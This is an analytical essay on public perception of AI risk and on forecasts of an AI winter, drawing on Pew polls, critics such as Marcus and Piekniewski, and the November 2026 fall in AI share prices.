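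In Grace's experience, when people smell smoke at home, one asks whether anyone else can smell it, another sniffs the air, and a third goes to look. She thinks societies respond to danger in much the same way. In two past cases, this didn't require a moment when everyone agreed. Some people were worried about the ozone layer before the US National Academy of Sciences backed their hypothesis in 1976, after which several countries banned the chemicals responsible. A few biologists raised concerns about experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and other scientists opposed those biologists up to the conference on the subject at Asilomar in California.

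Grace accepted that fear of looking foolish slows people down, and she was not sure the usual process would be fast enough for AI. Her examples are also mostly dangers that people eventually acted on. A fair test would include dangers that a few people noticed and everyone else ignored, but those are much harder to list.

Yudkowsky expected people to stay about equally unsure until AGI arrived, while Grace expected evidence and worry to build up along the way.

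### Public opinion after ChatGPT

Since 2021 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has asked US adults how they feel about the increased use of AI in daily life. Most of the respondents not shown in the table said they were equally concerned and excited.

| Date of survey | More concerned than excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 18% |
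| December 2022 | 38% | 15% |
| Summer 2023 | 52% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 10% |

Public concern about AI barely changed until two weeks after ChatGPT's release, rose by 14 points in the next eight months, and then stayed level for two years. AI improved greatly during those two years, with METR's estimate of the best models' time horizon growing from a few minutes to at least an hour.

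This pattern doesn't fit either account well. Yudkowsky's account leaves little room for a rapid change in how many people are worried. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* notes that some people saw ChatGPT as having some characteristics of an alarm, because it raised public awareness and attention to AI safety then increased significantly. But Yudkowsky had defined an alarm narrowly, as a sign after which everyone accepts that AGI is close, and in 2023 researchers' estimates of when AGI would arrive still differed by decades. Grace's account predicts a gradual rise in worry, but the surveys show a sudden rise and then no further increase.

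ChatGPT may not have caused all of the rise. OpenAI released the much stronger GPT-4 in March 2023. In May, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Grace had suggested two years earlier that a warning from Stephen Hawking was more like a fire alarm than AlphaGo's victory was, because a famous scientist had taken responsibility for judging the danger. Pew's surveys were too far apart to separate the effects of these events.

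The concern was also shallow, since hardly any Americans named computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem at the end of 2025.

Political action came later. The Los Angeles Times reported that data centres were among many voters' main concerns in the November 2026 elections, and that by the end of the year Congress and several state legislatures were working on rules for AI. A response that takes four years to build is closer to what Grace described. But the newspaper lists fears of an economic bubble, environmental damage and a technology race between countries. This backlash is poor evidence that the public has noticed how fast AI is improving, because a voter can oppose a data centre near her home while believing that chatbots are useless.

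### Whether AI is capable, fast-moving or welcome

In the second half of 2024, Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts, most of whom it found through the programmes of AI conferences. It published a comparison of the two groups in April 2025.

| | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 11% | 47% |
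| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 64% | 39% |
| Has used a chatbot | 33% | 98% |

The questions about positive effects and excitement measure whether people welcome AI. Someone can dread a technology because she thinks it works, so the answers don't show that the public underrates AI. The question about jobs comes closer to measuring beliefs about capability, and there the public expected a larger effect than the experts did. People who thought AI was feeble would have little reason to expect it to eliminate jobs, though some who expected job losses may distrust employers or expect any new technology to be bad for jobs.

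The experts' answers call for some caution too, because people who have chosen to work on AI are likely to think well of it, and many earn their living from it.

None of the questions in the table is about how fast AI is improving. A pollster could test people's sense of this by asking what the best system will be able to do in a year, then comparing their answers with the result. Most people underestimate exponential growth, so they may well guess too low, even if they are right about how capable today's systems are.

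### Whether the public was slow

Before 2022 the public had good reason to take little notice of AI news. Newspaper coverage was mostly optimistic during both the slump of the 1990s and the rise of neural networks, so readers could hardly tell from an optimistic article whether the field was in a slump or on the rise. Most readers also lost nothing by finding out late, since someone who would use a chatbot to write letters could learn about it on the day it became free.

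Waiting is sensible for a newspaper reader, but it does more harm to a student choosing a career that takes ten years of training, or to a government that needs several years to write a law. It can also be a bad policy for a ministry of education. All three would gain from following the research papers, or from asking someone who does, and accepting a few false alarms.

A history of broken promises also justifies doubting some claims more than others. Companies promise that a machine will work and that it will make people better off. ChatGPT let people test only the first promise. Someone who became convinced that the machines worked, but still doubted that she would benefit, would have moved from indifference to concern. This is one plausible explanation of Pew's figures for 2023, though Pew didn't track individuals to see who changed their minds or why.

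Once anyone could try a chatbot for free, it was harder to justify doubting that the machines worked. Yet in 2024 two thirds of American adults told Pew they had never used one, so most of the public was relying on what other people said. Trying a chatbot once isn't enough either. A person who caught ChatGPT inventing a fact in December 2022 and never went back was right about that version, but by 2025 her opinion was out of date. Samuel Bowman criticised research papers for the same mistake, citing tests of old language models as facts about current ones. Asking the same dozen questions every six months would have taken her an hour a year and given her a rough idea of the rate of improvement, which few newspaper stories provide.

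## Forecasts of a new AI winter from 2018 to 2026

People who know about AI's earlier booms often expect the present one to end the same way. Fournier-Viger's *Is the next artificial intelligence winter coming?* argued that the AI bubble had already burst twice, in the 1970s and 1980s, and that heavy investment in neural networks risked another collapse. In the 2022 survey of language researchers, 30 percent expected a winter in their own field within ten years.

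There have been too few AI winters to help much in predicting when another will start. Two general winters in AI's seventy years would suggest about a 13 percent chance of another starting in any given five years. If only the slump of the late 1980s was general, the figure is about 7 percent. A boom presumably raises the risk, but one or two examples can't show by how much. *The prospect of an AI winter*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also counts two earlier winters but gives only a 5 percent chance of another by 2030. It defines a winter as a fall of at least half in yearly global investment in AI, so anyone can check the forecast.

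Many people who forecast an AI winter claim both that the current method has limits and that funding will collapse. Either claim can be true without the other, and since 2018 the first has held up much better.

### Piekniewski and self-driving cars

In May 2018 the AI researcher Filip Piekniewski argued in *AI winter is well on its way* that people had oversold deep learning and that a winter was coming. He conceded that it did not show yet, since the NIPS conference was still full and companies still put AI in their press releases. He pointed to self-driving cars, because Tesla was already selling a self-driving feature that it promised to switch on later. In March an Uber car in driverless mode had killed a pedestrian in Arizona. That summer *Popular Science* listed the carmakers' deadlines (2018 for Tesla, 2019 for General Motors and 2021 for Ford) and called them increasingly misguided.

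Piekniewski also thought leading researchers had gone quiet. *The AI winter is well on its way* (2018), VentureBeat's reprint of his post, reports that the deep-learning researcher Andrew Ng tweeted 0.80 times a day in 2016 but only 0.26 times a day in the first months of 2018. It also gives a rate of 0.32 for 2015, the year before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, so infrequent tweeting was a poor sign of a coming winter. In *AI winter* (2018), a follow-up that October, Piekniewski reported that the post had received nearly a quarter of a million views and took its popularity as near proof that something was going on behind the scenes, though it showed only that many people shared his doubts.

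He was right about the cars. General Motors did not charge for driverless rides until June 2022, according to Huxiu's *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (2026), a study of 914 AI companies by the Chinese publication Beating. Self-driving companies did eventually lose most of their funding, but only after it had reached $11.1 billion in 2021. By 2023 it had fallen 85 percent, to $1.7 billion. Investors then put in $18.7 billion in the first eleven months of 2026 (all figures in 2025 dollars).

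AI as a whole had no such collapse. Private investment in AI worldwide fell from $145.4 billion in 2021 to $104.3 billion in 2023, then rose to $344.7 billion in 2025, according to Stanford University figures reported by Huxiu. The largest one-year fall was 22 percent, in 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, so someone who judged the field by its funding would have been most pessimistic just before interest in it grew rapidly.

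### Marcus's wall

Gary Marcus, who had tested GPT-3 on everyday knowledge, criticised deep learning itself in his 2022 Nautilus essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. He opened with Geoffrey Hinton's forecast about radiologists. According to Ladd's *Review 18*, a reader's summary, Marcus argued that deep learning was common in low-risk tasks but rare in high-risk ones, and that large language models failed to grasp the concepts behind their words. Marcus later told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling would not lead to AGI. He wanted to combine neural networks with classical AI, but did not think that would be enough either.

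"Hitting a wall" can mean that progress stops, that it slows, or that it continues without ever reaching AGI. The first was proved wrong within four months, when Google's Minerva scored much higher on the MATH benchmark than earlier models. Marcus says he meant the third, which is still an open question. It is also hard to test, because companies didn't rely on scale alone but added reinforcement learning and gave models tools such as calculators and search engines. If a mixture of methods eventually produces AGI, Marcus could fairly say that scaling by itself did not. Even if he is right, it doesn't follow that investors would leave, since a technology can be very profitable without being AGI.

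### Smaller gains from bigger models

In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Other news organisations described similar trouble at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI that year, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training had levelled off. Pre-training is the first stage of building a language model, when the model learns to predict text.

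The claim was narrow and probably correct. The scaling laws of 2020 had already implied that each further improvement would require far more resources than the last. But companies had begun to use computing power for reinforcement learning and for letting models reason at length before answering. On Epoch's index, the best models had been improving faster since the spring of 2024. One source of progress had weakened while progress as a whole sped up, so anyone who applied the reports to the whole field would have been wrong.

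GPT-5 caused a similar reaction in August 2025. Landymore recalls in *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall* that it made only marginal gains on benchmarks over its predecessor, that many users liked talking to it less, and that people began to discuss walls and winters again. The disappointment was partly due to the name, which suggested a large step up from GPT-4. OpenAI had released several stronger models since GPT-4, so users were comparing GPT-5 with a system only a few months old. By METR's estimates, GPT-5's time horizon was about 60 times as long as GPT-4's. Google's Gemini 3 restored some confidence in AI in November, and critics began to doubt OpenAI's lead instead.

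### How much progress the investors need

Yoshua Bengio thought AI progress was unlikely to stall, but he explained how a stall could lead to a winter. Landymore quotes him as saying that the people putting trillions into AI expect advances to continue at roughly the current pace, so an unforeseen difficulty could cause a financial crash. David Cahn of the investment firm Sequoia Capital argued that only AGI could justify the spending proposed for the next decade, which would make even a modest slowdown dangerous. The analyst Benedict Evans disagreed, arguing that changes to advertising, search and software would be worth a great deal without AGI. If he is right, most of the money would stay even if AI stopped well short of AGI.

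William Eden's forecast of an AI winter prompted a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He thought that AI systems were too unreliable and too hard to understand, that hardware limits would keep them from getting much better, and that they might not make enough money. Even if he was wrong about the technical problems, AI systems could still fail to make enough money, for instance if competition forced prices down to cost.

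Broken promises alone have not driven investors away. Beating collected 239 dated promises and predictions about AI, going back to 1958. Of the 124 it could grade, 13 came true on time. Elon Musk made 78 of the 239, and 95 were about self-driving cars, so the success rate may understate how accurate predictions were in the rest of the field. Investment more than doubled between 2021 and 2025, while most of these deadlines passed. Beating concludes that investors usually move from one kind of AI to another. For example, funding for computer vision fell by two thirds in the two years after 2020, and companies building large language models later raised far more than vision companies had lost.

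### The market fall of November 2026

The largest market fall of the boom came after three years of rapid progress, without a technical failure. It began with the third-quarter results of the "hyperscalers", the large cloud companies that build most AI data centres. The Business Times' *Big Tech's US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026) reports that Google's owner, Alphabet, lost nearly $500 billion in market value on 29 October, its worst day ever. Its free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, had fallen from $24.5 billion a year earlier to minus $9.1 billion. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) adds that revenue growth in search, the business that paid for Google's AI, had slowed from 19 percent to 12 percent since the first quarter because people were reading the AI's summaries instead of clicking through pages of links.

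Bank of America surveyed fund managers from 6 to 12 November, before the worst week. Mint's *AI boom euphoria fades* (2026) reports that a record net 38 percent thought companies were investing too much. The net figure is the share who said too much minus the share who said too little. Fifty-two percent expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a spending cut within six months, up from 30 percent in October according to Globes' *לראשונה זה 20 שנה* (2026). Yet only about 3 percent expected a recession.

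In the week to 20 November the Nasdaq, the American stock index with the most technology companies, fell 10 percent, its worst week since March 2020. Croucher (2026), in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, puts the loss in its companies' value at more than $4 trillion. Daily Sabah gives the same figure for the fall in value of seven large technology companies over six weeks. The two figures overlap, so adding them would count some losses twice. Chipmakers did worse than the index. A large fund that holds their shares was 42 percent below its summer peak, according to Mint (2026).

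Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time that Thursday. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, and CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) both report that it sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion. The total would reach $93.5 billion if the banks running the sale used their option to buy more shares. Daily Sabah gives a figure of $91 billion, which matches neither total. The shares rose 17 percent on the first day, lost half of that gain on the second, and dropped below $83 the following week.

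NHPR's *The AI boom had a really bad week* names several causes:

- The Federal Reserve had raised interest rates in September for the first time in more than three years, which made it more expensive to borrow for data centres.
- Democrats had won both chambers of Congress after promising to regulate AI more strictly and slow the building of data centres.
- Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned during a personal scandal.
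- Investors feared that AI companies owed one another so much that trouble at one could spread to the rest.

Nobody can measure how much each cause contributed, and journalists usually find reasons for a fall after it has happened. Even so, the list does not include a disappointing model.

Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November, and prices recovered much of the loss. The Standard's *Wall Street ends up, led by rebounding Alphabet, other AI stocks* reports that the Nasdaq fell 3.8 percent in November and that Anthropic's shares closed at $106.45. But in early December, *Wall Street Schluss* (2026) reported that investors were leaving AI shares for safer ones, as the Dow Jones rose for a seventh day and the Nasdaq 100 fell.

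Economists at Cambridge and London Business School used language models to score 170 years of articles in *The Economist* for signs of speculation. Wilkins (2026), in *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment*, reports that they put the probability of an AI bubble in September at 97 percent, against 94 percent before the dot-com crash. They also found that the press often warns of bubbles that never come. Even if the 97 percent is right, it concerns share prices, which can be far too high even while the technology keeps improving.

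### Share prices beside revenue and spending

By early December 2026, there was no evidence that funding for AI or interest in it had fallen sharply across the field, so the market fall was not yet an AI winter. The table uses figures from Croucher, Moran and Business Standard.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's revenue in its latest quarter and a year earlier | Under $58 billion | $115.8 billion |
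| Anthropic's revenue, January to September | $2.5 billion | $33.2 billion |
| Google's cloud revenue, third quarter | About $15 billion | $30.7 billion |
| Capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, third quarter | $113 billion | $207 billion |

Planned spending had held up too. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the same four companies' combined plans for 2026 at $720–740 billion in October, up from a little over $640 billion in January. Microsoft had cut its plan by $5 billion because suppliers were late in delivering capacity. On the Friday that the Nasdaq fell by more than 5 percent, METR published new tests on which AI was still improving rapidly.

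These figures are weaker evidence than they look. The companies gave their October plans before the worst of the fall, so the plans can't show how the companies will respond to it. Nvidia's revenue is mostly other companies' spending on AI, so the first and last rows partly count the same money. Nvidia also invests in its customers and lends to them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends $8 billion of it on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's revenue rises by $8 billion although nobody outside the industry has bought anything. Anthropic's revenue is better evidence of demand, but some of its customers are young companies spending their investors' money.

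A fall in share prices harms a company when it needs to raise more money. The company keeps what it has already raised, as Anthropic did when its shares dropped below $83, but it has to sell more shares to raise the same amount. Raising $10 billion takes 100 million shares at $100 each, but 200 million at $50, and existing owners may refuse to give up so much of the company. Alphabet and Meta were planning share sales of $85 billion and $95 billion, according to Business Standard, so share prices matter to them more than they would have a few years ago.

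### Who can withdraw the money

In the 1980s AI depended on a few sponsors, and DARPA's leaders could end the autonomous land vehicle program with a single decision. Today thousands of lenders and shareholders fund AI alongside the hyperscalers, and no official could stop it in the same way. But these investors all watch the same interest rates and the same few companies, so they may well change their minds together. By Beating's estimate, AI took 83 percent of American venture capital in 2026, up from 35 percent in 2021, leaving fewer investors with their money elsewhere.

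Debt also changes what counts as a broken promise, because it makes the requirement in the promise–requirement cycle stricter. DARPA judged a vehicle by whether it could drive, but a lender wants interest on fixed dates, and a data centre that runs excellent models can still earn too little to pay it. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports that five large technology companies issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026.

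The hyperscalers could probably survive without lenders. LaC News24 cites a Bank of America estimate that they will invest $1,163 billion in 2027 and run about $163 billion short of cash. That implies roughly $1,000 billion from their own operations, so without loans they could still spend over a third more than the four largest planned for 2026. The estimate may cover more than four companies, and it assumes that revenue keeps growing quickly. But companies such as CoreWeave, which borrows heavily to build data centres for others, have no search engine or online shop to fund their spending. Anthropic has acknowledged that it may have to borrow even after its record share sale.

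### A correction or the start of a slump

On the optimistic reading, investors are correcting how they finance AI while the technology keeps improving. Croucher compares this with the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s, when companies laid far more cable than anyone needed and many went bankrupt, but demand eventually caught up with the supply. Railways went through similar booms and busts. In a 2025 interview quoted by the Los Angeles Times, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, compared AI with the early internet. He said there was "clearly a lot of excess investment" in the internet, but that nobody doubts it was profound.

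Self-driving cars are a closer precedent, because they depend on AI. Waymo had a wealthy parent company and kept expanding its driverless taxi service while funding for the industry collapsed. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary and once Waymo's main rival, lost more than $10 billion and did not survive as an independent company. A bust can therefore end most of the companies and jobs in an industry even if the technology survives.

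The comparison with cables and railways has a weakness. Cable laid in 1999 was still useful ten years later, while an AI chip bought in 2026 will probably be outdated within a few years. If demand takes a decade to catch up, the buildings and power lines will still be worth something, but most of the chips won't.

Pessimists start from the same fall in prices. NDTV Profit's *The AI Trade is Done* (2026) predicts that funding will dry up in 2027 and that the deals between Nvidia and its customers will unwind almost as fast as their shares fell. Fakti.bg's *The AI bubble has partially burst, but the major risk remains* (2026) says that companies that can't raise money could postpone data centres, chipmakers would then lose orders, and their lower revenue would discourage further investment.

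Such a slump could slow research more than the last one did. Judea Pearl could develop Bayesian networks in the 1980s without a data centre, but the most advanced models now need enormous amounts of computing power, and each further step needs far more. But bankrupt owners would also sell or rent out their chips cheaply. University researchers who can't afford them now might benefit, as buyers of bandwidth did after 2000.

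Fitzgerald's figures imply that the four largest companies spent about $250 billion in 2024. If they halved their 2026 spending, the fall would be large enough to meet the definition of a winter in *The prospect of an AI winter*, but they would still spend about $365 billion a year. Researchers would have more new hardware than they had in 2024, though far less than their employers had planned for.

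Croucher suggests watching spending plans, free cash flow and the extra interest that lenders demand on hyperscalers' debt. Those figures measure financing, but telling a correction from a research slump also requires measures of demand and capability.

| Figure | In a financing correction | In a slump that reaches research |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' spending plans for 2027 | Growth slows or stops | Several companies make deep cuts |
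| Extra interest on their debt | Rises, then settles | Keeps rising until some can't borrow |
| AI sales to customers who don't rely on AI investors | Keep growing | Stall or fall |
| Computing power used to train new models | Keeps growing | Levels off or falls |
| Time horizons on long tasks | Keep doubling at about the recent rate | Take much longer to double |

The hyperscalers usually publish their spending plans for the year at the end of January, so the data for the first row will arrive first. Time horizons would probably change last, because laboratories can keep training models for a year or more in data centres already under construction. A record benchmark score in spring 2027 would therefore be poor evidence that the slump had not begun.
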